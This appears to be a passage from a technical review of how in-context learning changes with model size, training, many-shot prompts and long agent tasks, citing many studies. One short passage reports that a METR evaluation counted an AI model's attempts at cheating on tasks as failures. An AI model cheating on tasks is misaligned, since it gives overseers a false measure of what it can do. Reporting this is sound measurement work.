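*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* shows the same kind of weighing with images at several model sizes. Its pictures include animals with the wrong number of legs, such as a three-legged peacock. A model can answer "how many legs?" by recalling that birds have two or by counting. Examples with other odd animals should shift weight towards counting. Both strategies give the same answer for a normal peacock, so the shift should make little difference there.

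The results match this prediction. Across five tasks, sixteen examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. They raised the accuracy of the 32B model by 15.1 points on altered pictures and lowered it by 1.6 on ordinary ones. On the task of naming the colour of a wrongly coloured animal, the gain rose with model size, from 0.3 points at 4 billion parameters to 6.7 at 8 billion, 15.3 at 32 billion and 18.9 at 235 billion.

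The researchers did not fit the two-task formula, so these gains could come from faster updating, a higher ceiling or both. They found that examples helped less when the underlying visual skill was weak. This suggests that the ceiling matters, because a model that counts badly gains little from shifting weight to counting.

### How well the two formulas fit

Arora and colleagues first tested the formulas on small models they had trained themselves. The training text came from five random processes, all equally common, and the models had to work out from the examples which process was generating the text. The models had 1 to 16 layers and about 8 to 114 million parameters, and each used roughly the same training compute. The models with one or two layers did not learn from context on this test.

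The error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual probability, divided by the average actual probability. When fitted to the whole curve, the two formulas had almost the same error, 0.0279 for the Bayesian law and 0.0274 for the power law. Predicting the rest of the curve from its first 5% is harder and more useful. The Bayesian law had the lower error on this test, 0.0493 compared with 0.0621 for the power law.

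That advantage depends on the size of the model and on how much of the curve is already known:

| Layers | Bayesian law, from first 5% | Power law, from first 5% | Bayesian law, from first 10% | Power law, from first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0623 | 0.0790 | 0.0508 | 0.0546 |
| 4 | 0.0577 | 0.0675 | 0.0459 | 0.0514 |
| 8 | 0.0423 | 0.0499 | 0.0519 | 0.0362 |
| 12 | 0.0431 | 0.0526 | 0.0356 | 0.0328 |
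| 16 | 0.0413 | 0.0618 | 0.0352 | 0.0327 |

When 10% of the curve was available, the power law was better for the three deepest models. The Bayesian law seems most useful when very few points are available, though a builder who has tried only a handful of examples is in that situation.

The fitted priors were roughly equal, as expected, because the five processes were equally common. The efficiency coefficient rose with example length, and rose more in larger models. This is modest evidence that larger models update faster when each example contains more information, but it comes from artificial text and very small networks.

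Arora and colleagues fitted the formulas to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Two of the datasets, CREAK and LogiQA, measure capabilities. CREAK contains factual statements to be judged true or false, and LogiQA is a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning. The researchers filled each context window with examples but used only the first 90% of it, because many of the models got worse near the end. The table gives the error of the Bayesian law for six of the seven models.

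| Model | CREAK | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.057 | 0.106 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.041 | 0.128 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.032 | 0.115 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.136 | 0.124 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.077 | 0.190 |

The power law's errors were within 0.01 of these in every case, and most of the differences between formulas across the whole experiment were not statistically significant. On CREAK, the formulas fit the curves of larger models better. On LogiQA, the error was lowest for the 1-billion-parameter model. These errors measure how well a formula fits a model's curve, so they don't show whether larger models learn faster or slower.

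Answering that question would require the fitted constants at each size. Arora and colleagues list the efficiency coefficient for only one size of real model, Llama 3.1 8B, and it can be hard to interpret. On LogiQA it was 1.54 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.03 for the version with only pretraining, a 46-fold difference. But the pretrained version's probability of a correct answer, once it has identified the right task, was only 0.23 on questions with four options. That is no better than guessing, so its coefficient doesn't measure how fast it learns.

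Arora and colleagues consider Bayesian updating compatible with how language models behave, but they do not claim to have proved that the models work this way, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

### Adding training compute to the formula

Neither formula contains the size of the model, so researchers have to fit it again for every model. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, put training compute and context length into one equation. With *T* for training compute and *m* for the length of the prompt in tokens, it is

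performance = [1 − exp(−*A*(*T*/*T*₀)^*α*)] × [1 − exp(−*B*(*m*/*m*₀)^*β*)] × penalty

Both brackets rise towards one, the first as training compute grows and the second as the prompt gets longer. The penalty is close to one while the prompt fits in the context window and close to zero once it doesn't. The other six symbols are constants fitted separately for each kind of task.

Montgomery and colleagues fitted the equation to Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, each in six versions with context windows from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They used 65,500 test instances in arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation, with up to 511 examples in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the equation's average error was 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common sense and 0.007 for translation. When the researchers refitted it without prompts over 10,000 tokens, it still extrapolated well to those prompts,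 with errors of 0.017, 0.067 and 0.006.

Multiplying the two brackets requires a strong assumption about model size. The first bracket acts as a ceiling, which for arithmetic is about 13% for the 7B model and 16% for the 13B model. The second is the share of that ceiling that a prompt of a given length reaches. This share is the same for every model, so a prompt that takes the small model halfway to its ceiling must also take the large one halfway. The equation therefore allows only one of the three ways that size could help, which is a higher ceiling. A good fit to two models of similar size is weak evidence that the other two ways don't occur.

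Comparing the two models doesn't separate the effect of size from that of compute either, because both were first pretrained on the same 2 trillion tokens. Montgomery and colleagues acknowledge that the range of compute is narrow and that the equation leaves out differences in training data and post-training.

They tested the equation on five other models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For Llama-2-70B, from the same family, all three predictions were within about 0.03 of the actual scores. In common-sense reasoning, however, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.26 higher than predicted, Gemma-2-9B 0.05 higher and Gemma-2-27B 0.10 lower. The equation predicted much more improvement with compute than the Gemma family showed.

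*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) relates model size to one narrow use of context, keeping track of which items are paired. A model's capacity, measured as the number of pairings at which recall drops to half, grew roughly as its number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size multiplied its capacity by about 1.8. The fit covers 11 models from four families and leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. The uncertainty interval for the exponent, 0.67 to 1.25, includes 1, which would mean that capacity grows in proportion to model size.

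### Hundreds or thousands of examples

Long context windows let researchers test models with many more examples than GPT-3's window could hold. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with hundreds or thousands of examples. Adding examples generally improved performance, both on classification and on tasks that require longer answers. The paper tested only one model, so its results can't show whether the gain depends on model size.

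Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found large gains in a small model, a version of Llama 2 7B with a context window of 80,000 tokens. Across five classification tasks with 6 to 151 possible labels, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average and by up to 50.8 points. Performance kept rising past 2,000 examples on some tasks.

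Most of this gain seems to come from the model looking up similar examples. Bertsch and colleagues changed the model's attention so that each example could draw only on a small group of nearby examples, while the test question could still draw on all of them. On a task with 77 kinds of bank enquiry, groups of 50 recovered 95% of normal performance. Picking the most similar examples for each question added 51.5 points when the prompt had one example, but only 4.9 points when it had 1,500, since a prompt that long usually contains a close match anyway.

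This process differs from the one in the Bayesian law, where the weight on a single task keeps rising. An example of a customer reporting a stolen card barely helps a model label a question about exchange rates. The thousandth example helps because it may resemble the next question.

Bertsch and colleagues also tried two much stronger models, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the task with 151 labels, using 50 to 3,000 examples. Both improved at first but levelled off fairly early. Some of their improvement came from giving fewer answers that weren't on the list of labels. The small models couldn't make this error because the researchers allowed them to give only valid labels, so the comparison with the 7B model is only rough.

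Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) make a cleaner comparison in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, testing two model sizes from each of two families. They first sorted tasks by whether removing the most similar 10% of examples hurt performance more than removing the least similar 10%. The table gives average scores at increasing prompt lengths for the five tasks where it did.

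| Model | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Gain from 1,000 to 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.6 | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 30.2 | 62.9 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 41.1 |

Up to 64,000 tokens, the larger Llama model stayed roughly seven or eight points ahead of the smaller one. The larger Qwen2 model gained about four points more than the smaller one. The larger models closed about 65% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 57% for the small Llama model and 53% for the small Qwen2 model. A builder who needs a fixed score could also use a shorter prompt with the larger model, since Llama 70B reached 66 with 8,000 tokens and Llama 8B needed 16,000.

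On the other eleven tasks, which include mathematics, summarisation and logic puzzles, longer prompts added little at any model size. Llama 70B scored 53.3 with 1,000 tokens and 54.4 with 64,000.

Some large models' scores dropped sharply at 128,000 tokens. Llama 70B fell to 18.6 on these eleven tasks, below the 34.4 of Llama 8B, and Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, fell to 16.7. Qwen2 72B held steady at 48.2. In mathematics, Llama 70B often kept repeating parts of its reasoning. Zou and colleagues suspect that it had too little training on texts of that length. They ran the largest open models in compressed form, which may have contributed, but they expect the pattern to hold without compression.

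### Curves that flatten or fall

Performance can drop well before the context window is full. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered 76% of a set of science questions correctly with 256 examples and 73% with 512. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compared 8 examples with 250 to 400 on hard mathematics, school mathematics and graduate-level science, and found no overall improvement. On the hard mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.3%. The researchers suggest that the model could already do these tasks, and they noticed more formatting errors with the longer prompts. Under the Bayesian law, this would mean the model was already at its ceiling, but the law cannot represent a drop in accuracy.

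Even the first few examples can have irregular effects. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had models sort 200 news articles into four topics and scored them from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 with no examples to 0.86 with one, then fell to 0.55 with eight. Llama 3.3 70B did best with no examples, at 0.91, and dropped to 0.64 with two. The study used one small dataset and varied the choice of examples little, so it is weak evidence about size, but it is a good reason to measure performance at a few different example counts before trusting any formula. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) also found uneven effects in the Qwen family on simple, self-contained instructions. Three examples helped the models with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters but not those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion.

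For problems that need several steps of reasoning, the type of model matters more than its size. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 examples, each with a full worked solution. Adding examples had unstable effects on models without special training for reasoning and often lowered their accuracy, even for Llama 3.3 70B. Models trained to reason before answering improved with more examples, from Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion.

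A formula that only counts examples leaves out the effects of the model's reasoning, the choice of examples and their order. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2% with 16 worked solutions to 73.1% with 128, while its reasoning became 24% shorter. With reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 solutions. Choosing solutions to similar-looking questions, which works well for classification, made results worse, probably because two problems can look alike and need different methods. The order of the solutions mattered more as their number grew, whereas Bertsch and colleagues had found that order mattered less with more examples in classification.

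## How training changes in-context learning at a fixed size

DeepSeek built two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, from the same 671-billion-parameter network. It trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic, and trained R1 on example answers and general instructions as well. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that R1-Zero scored 46.6% and R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions in its prompt. Following an instruction is in-context learning in the broad sense, so training changed this ability a great deal with no change in size. Llama 3 8B's lead over Llama 65B at learning rules, and the mixed effect of instruction tuning on how Flan-PaLM handles new labels, also suggest that in-context learning depends on training as well as size.

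A model can often lower its training loss either by storing an answer in its weights or by reading it from the context. The training data, the length of training and the amount of text in each sequence all affect which it learns to do.

### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to label drawings of written characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled drawings and then an unlabelled one. Three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled drawing, so the model could solve the task by copying their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise it.

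To find out which method a model used, Singh and colleagues tested it on sequences with the labels 0 and 1, randomly assigned each time so that memorised labels were useless. Accuracy on these sequences rose well above chance and later fell back, but the training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed. The decline did not appear in an earlier study with the same set-up because that study stopped after 500,000 training steps, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million.

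Deeper networks lost in-context learning about as fast as shallower ones, but wider networks, which keep a longer vector at each position, reached a higher peak and declined more slowly. This was apparently because in-context learning and memorisation competed less for space. Adding more characters to the training data also slowed the decline, and so did making a few characters common and most rare, as words are in language. A penalty on large weights prevented the decline for as long as the researchers trained the models, but those models memorised very little.

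A follow-up paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), found that late in training a two-layer model still picked one of the labels in the context, but it picked the one it had memorised for that character, regardless of which example the label was next to. When two characters' labels were swapped in the context, the model followed the swap early in training and ignored it later, much as a small language model ignores flipped labels on reviews. The heads that copy labels hardly changed, but the first-layer heads stopped passing on information about the previous token, which induction heads need. In-context learning lasted when the context included the exact drawing to be labelled, probably because an exact match is easier to find.

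Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer a mathematical explanation of the fading. In their task, a prompt contains examples *y*ᵢ = *β* · *x*ᵢ plus noise of variance *ε*², and the hidden weights *β* come from a fixed pool of training tasks. The lowest training error comes from averaging the answers of the tasks in the pool:

prediction = Σₜ *w*ₜ(*β*ₜ · *x*) / Σₜ *w*ₜ, where *w*ₜ = exp[−Σᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *β*ₜ · *x*ᵢ)² / 2*ε*²]

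This method is the same Bayesian weighing of candidate tasks that Arora and colleagues used, with only the training tasks as candidates. It handles a new task badly because it treats the task as one of the training tasks or a mixture of them. The best method for a new task is a regression on the examples in the prompt that ignores the training tasks.

Turnbull and Simon analysed a kernel machine, which is simple enough that they could calculate the order in which it learns. It first learns the simple polynomial parts of the averaging formula. The parts up to degree three come close to the regression, whose main term multiplies an example's input, its label and the new input. More complex parts then pull the predictions towards the pool, so on this account a model generalises because it has not finished memorising.

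The theory also suggests how to delay the fading. Turnbull and Simon delayed it in transformers by removing the more complex statistical patterns from the pool, without adding any tasks. More varied training tasks can also help. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), transformers trained on tasks with little variety memorised them immediately. With moderate variety, they generalised first and memorised later, and with high variety, they often kept generalising.

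Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, looked for fading in language models trained on ordinary text, unlike the models above. They used saved training checkpoints of the MultiBERTs, which fill in missing words. They trained a small classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using a model's internal vectors, then tested it on sentences like "The dog is happy", with random vectors in place of the noun and adjective so that only the sentence's structure could help. Accuracy rose early in the language models' training and fell to chance by the end, and a similar decline appeared in Pythia-1.4B. Models also came to rely less on context for familiar words, but this change was slower.

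Completely unfamiliar tokens are rare because tokenizers usually split a new word into known pieces. In 2023, Singh and colleagues knew of no documented case of in-context learning fading in a large language model, and suggested that the many rare words in language delay it. Fading remains a possible risk of very long training for current models, but nobody has shown that it affects ordinary few-shot prompts.

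### Training with more context

During training, a model may be less likely to store useful information that is already in its context. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) tested this idea in pretraining and fine-tuning.

Researchers pretrained models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books, varying only the context window. Scores on SuperGLUE and on closed-book multiple-choice questions improved until the window reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined. Loss on ordinary text was lowest with a window of about 8,192 tokens. The pattern was the same at all four sizes. Training with longer windows uses more computation, so a lack of computation can't explain the decline.

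The prompts in these tests contained only the test item, so the tests measure how much long-context training hurts performance when there is little context. The same models may have become better at using a long prompt. Part of the decline may also come from a mismatch between the length of the training window and the length of the test items. Uzunoglu and colleagues found some evidence that the best window depends on how long the test items are, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' results with eight-token training.

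The fine-tuning experiment measured the use of context directly. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were about the question's subject. Models trained with a larger share of relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer. They did worse with no documents, and documents supporting a wrong answer misled them more. All three effects appeared at every model size.

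If the shop fine-tuned a model on customer questions that always came with the right policy page, the model would probably get better at using the page and worse at answering when the harness failed to find it.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trace the change to where learning happens in the network. Earlier research links feed-forward networks to stored knowledge, while attention heads bring in information from the context. During training, each weight's gradient indicates how to change that weight to lower the loss. When the prompt contained relevant documents, the gradients in the feed-forward networks shrank relative to those in the attention heads in 19 of 20 comparisons. The same shift occurred in pretraining as the context window grew.

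Gradient sizes alone don't prove that this shift changes behaviour, so the researchers also fine-tuned some models by updating only one kind of component. Updating only the feed-forward networks gave better results without documents and made misleading documents less harmful to performance. Updating only the attention heads gave better results with supporting documents but made the models easier to mislead.

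They also prove that a longer context can reduce what a model needs to store. Let *I*ₖ(*ρ*) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold for a model with context length *k* to keep its expected error at or below *ρ*. For any longer context *m*,

*I*ₘ(*ρ*) ≤ *I*ₖ(*ρ*)

because a model can always ignore the extra text. The proof doesn't say that training will find the solution that stores less. In experiments with tiny models, extra demonstrations increased reliance on context for flipping bits and editing strings, but hardly at all for arithmetic modulo 10 or a letter-shifting cipher. The researchers think the effect appears only when reading the demonstrations is easier than learning the rule.

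### Removing parameters from a trained model

Storing facts also seems to need more parameters than reading does. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters by deleting the less important weights. The table gives the share of weights they could delete before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value, for example from 60% to below 57%.

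| Task | Share of weights deleted |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 30% |
| Factual questions from memory (WebQuestions) | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a supporting passage | 50% |
| Search-engine questions with a supporting passage | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that contradicts the known fact | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule from 32 examples | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree from 32 examples | 70% |

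Separately trained models of different sizes gave a similar result. On questions answered from memory, OPT-13B's accuracy was more than 5% below OPT-30B's. With a supporting passage, OPT-6.7B stayed within 5% of OPT-30B's accuracy with less than a quarter of the parameters.

A small model that receives the right document can therefore come close to a much larger one at finding an answer in it. The evidence is weaker for harder uses of context. The rule-learning tasks used lists of only four numbers, whereas Jerry Wei and colleagues found a clear advantage for the largest model with lists of 16. Jin and colleagues made their linear task harder and found that pruned models still performed well, but a pruned model keeps what it learned at full size, which a model trained small may never learn. For the shop, a small model may be enough to look up the return limit, but it may not be enough to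 combine several rules from a long policy.

### Worked examples for reasoning models

Reasoning training rewards a model for working through problems to a correct answer, and a model trained this way can perform worse when its prompt includes worked examples. Guo and colleagues found that few-shot prompts consistently lowered DeepSeek-R1's performance. They advise users to describe the problem and the output format instead.

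Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested the effect of worked examples on three Qwen3 models and two models trained on R1's output, with up to 32 billion parameters. For each test problem, they searched a collection of 114,000 problems for the most similar ones and put full worked solutions to them in the prompt. Accuracy fell for all five models on both the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the GPQA Diamond science questions. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, three examples lowered it by 4 to 8%.

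Wang and colleagues identify two causes. A model may copy steps from a problem that only looks similar, or it may fail to apply the worked example's method to the new problem. In one problem, no three chairs in a row could be chosen, and the worked example showed how to turn such a rule into a list of forbidden patterns. The model skipped the list and ruled out any two neighbouring chairs.

Wang and colleagues' illustration of copying is less convincing, because the step they treat as an error carried over from the example is correct. The problem was about numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This is right because the digits total 36, and no other pair of sums makes the number divisible by 11.

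Presenting the examples differently reversed the loss. In Wang and colleagues' method, the model first compares the example with the new problem and writes down which techniques should transfer. It then solves the problem from those notes, without seeing the worked solution. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 34% to 48% on AIME. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points. With an added self-correction step, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scored 12 points higher than when it answered directly.

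Chung and colleagues' reasoning models, by contrast, improved when given more worked solutions. But Wang and colleagues chose their examples by similarity, and that method also made results worse in Chung and colleagues' tests. The geometry scores in those tests are all for 16 or more solutions, so they don't show that worked solutions are better than none.

A fall in accuracy could mean that reasoning training has damaged the ability to learn from examples. Testing this requires examples that contain something the model can't already know. Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, asked models to sort Amazon reviews into five levels from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive". The boundary between "Positive" and "Strongly Positive" depends on the people who labelled the reviews, and examples can show the model where it lies.

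| Model | No examples | 5 examples | 30 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 8 billion | 54.5% | 51.0% | 64.1% | 62.1% |
| R1-distilled, 32 billion | 65.0% | 69.5% | 75.5% | 79.3% |
| R1-distilled, 70 billion | 60.3% | 62.8% | 71.1% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 76.8% | 81.1% | 91.3% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 68.8% | 79.5% | 81.7% |

With 30 examples, R1 gained 14.5 points and GPT-4o gained 8.2, so reasoning training had not removed R1's ability to learn from examples. The examples contained only reviews and labels, so R1 had no worked reasoning to copy. Each column used a single random set of examples, so the peak at 30 may be due to chance. The smaller models were trained on R1's output, and their gains do not increase steadily with size.

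*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds that R1 readily follows its context when the context contradicts what it learned in training, but often produces nonsense when the context or its own reasoning gets too long. Long worked solutions could therefore hurt its performance where short labelled examples would not.

In other cases the examples have little left to add. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested models on easy logic problems with no examples and with eight. With the examples, Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 78.6%, while Qwen2.5-32B's rose only from 95.0% to 96.0%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the gain shrank from 4.7 points at 7 billion parameters to 2.4 at 14 billion and 1.0 at 32 billion. The share of errors removed changed much less, at 28%, 30% and 20% for the same three sizes, and the last figure is uncertain because scores varied by more than a point between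 runs. The gain therefore shrank mostly because the larger models had fewer errors to correct.

### Training a model to use its prompt

Developers can also train models deliberately for in-context learning, though the gains have so far been narrow. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that define word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. A prompt might show that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um" and then ask for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um".

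Six of 17 models strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

The ability to combine definitions can also arrive very late in training. At some point between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the requested word began to influence OLMo-2-7B's answer more than the nearest example did. The model's accuracy on a four-way choice rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could reliably write the answer only at about 3.6 trillion. Baichuan2-7B's score on ICLEval, which tests copying and simple rule-following, had levelled off after far fewer tokens, so a model may finish learning those skills long before it can combine definitions.

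Yang and colleagues continued the pretraining of SmolLM2-1.7B, replacing 3% of the text with synthetic documents that define endings and require their use. Within 50 million tokens, the model almost stopped preferring the copied answer and wrote 56% of the missing words correctly. By the end of training it wrote nearly all of them correctly, with no measurable harm to its predictions on general text. Ordinary passages that define a term and use it later had no such effect, so the model apparently needed practice at answering from definitions. In five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the improvement from similar training did not carry over to other tests of combining rules.

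Another kind of training generalized further. The researchers had a language model rewrite real documents as exercises that define a label, term or rule and then ask a question that can be answered only by using the definition. They fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on 57 million tokens of these exercises and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the original documents. On classification tasks with made-up labels, the exercises raised accuracy by 17.6 points for question types, 17.2 for encyclopedia topics and 3.7 for Yahoo topics, although none of these datasets appeared in the exercises. The model did not improve on the word endings, and it got a few points worse at reasoning about relationships described in the prompt.

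Better label learning can also make a model easier to mislead, as it did when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on arbitrary labels.

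## How an agent uses its context during one long task

The examples in a few-shot prompt are usually correct, because a person chose them. Halfway through a long task, an agent reads mostly its own earlier actions and the results its tools returned, and some of that may be wrong. It may also have to find information missing from its prompt. Larger models get through more steps without a mistake, but size alone has not stopped them from building on their mistakes.

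### The loop

Suppose a customer of the shop writes that a lamp arrived broken five weeks ago and asks for a refund. The agent handles this by repeating four steps:

1. The harness puts together the context, which holds the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's message and everything that has happened so far in this task.
2. The model reads the context and writes its next action, often after some reasoning. Here it might look up the delivery date.
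3. The harness runs the action and receives a result.
4. The harness adds the action and the result to the context and starts again, until the model writes a final reply.

The model does only the second step. It learns the details of this case through in-context learning: the shop accepts returns for 45 days, the lookup tool needs an order number, and the first lookup failed because of a typing error. Training has already taught it to read English, subtract dates and write a valid tool call. Both can help the model handle the failed lookup, since post-training can teach it how to react to error messages in general, but only the context contains this one.

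The harness affects performance too, because it controls what the model can see. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, give the context at step *t* as

context = [task instructions; answer format; the last *C* observations, actions and rewards]

so anything older than *C* steps is gone. Their software searched each reply for a valid action and picked one at random if it found none. A formatting slip could therefore look like a poor decision.

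### How small gains compound

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same formula for answers with several tokens. Setting *p*^*t* equal to a chosen success rate *s* gives the longest task the model completes that often:

*t* = ln *s* / ln *p*

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length.

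| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Halving the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of task that the model has an even chance of finishing, from 69 steps to 138. A test with a few hundred single-step questions could easily miss that difference. Each further doubling needs a smaller gain in accuracy, and the next one, to about 277 steps, takes another quarter of a percentage point. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can complete keeps doubling.

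The formula assumes that steps fail independently, that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Repair can matter as much as accuracy: if an agent with 99% accuracy per step notices and fixes half of its errors before they do harm, its effective accuracy is 99.5%, and it can complete tasks about twice as long with the same chance of success.

Measurements on real tasks are much less clear. The research organisation METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. That estimate counts attempts at cheating as failures. Counting them as successes raises it above 270 hours, and METR considers neither number robust.

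### Errors that lead to more errors

To test long execution on its own, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning and almost no outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. For example, if "bread" is 17 and "chair" is −40, a model given "bread" and then "chair" should report 17 and then −23.

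The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, first without any written reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy were the same on every turn, it would get at most about 95.5% of turns right.

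In both families, larger models lasted more turns, and the benefit did not seem to shrink as size increased. The researchers had at most four sizes per family, so they did not fit a scaling law. Because most of the models could do a single turn, the advantage of size appeared only over many turns. The models did very well when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, but had difficulty when they had to keep a running total at the same time.

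Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Either the longer context or the mistakes in it could be the cause. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of its answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong.

When the history contained no errors, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But both large and small models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and report that it increased with model size.

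They suggest it has the same origin as in-context learning, since in both cases the model produces a likely continuation of its context. In the Bayesian account by Arora and colleagues, a series of wrong totals would be evidence that the task is to produce wrong totals. A model that picks up patterns from correct demonstrations could also pick up a pattern of wrong totals.

Reasoning training did remove the effect, at least in Qwen3. With reasoning switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Rewarding correct answers during training may weaken the model's tendency to continue a pattern. Or the model may have approached each turn afresh because it no longer saw its reasoning from earlier turns. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, which suggests that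 the training mattered.

Reasoning also helped when the model received many words at once. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers when it had to answer directly, while R1, a reasoning model of the same size, could add more than 100. Among models that wrote out their reasoning, larger ones still completed more turns when given ten words per turn.

Two simpler remedies had mixed results. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked much better, but this task suits that approach because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. The refund agent, though, could not safely drop the customer's first message from its context.

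The same problem may also occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (questions for AI assistants), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks simulated in text). These estimates are rough, because an agent that keeps repeating a useless search may be copying its own behaviour or may have found nothing better to try.

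### Accuracy in longer inputs

Tests with an error-free history measure the effect of length alone, and in those tests larger models lost less accuracy. Results from the variable-tracking test of Qwen3 models fit this pattern, but the sharp drop that Zou and colleagues saw in Llama 3.1 70B at 128,000 tokens does not. Larger size seems to help at context lengths a model has been trained on well, but may not help at longer ones.

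Context windows have since grown from about 128,000 tokens to a million, according to Breunig's *The State of Context Engineering* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that a fuller window can slightly impair performance, but gives no measurements. The comparisons by model size stop at 128,000 tokens and cover models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how much accuracy current models lose in a million-token context.

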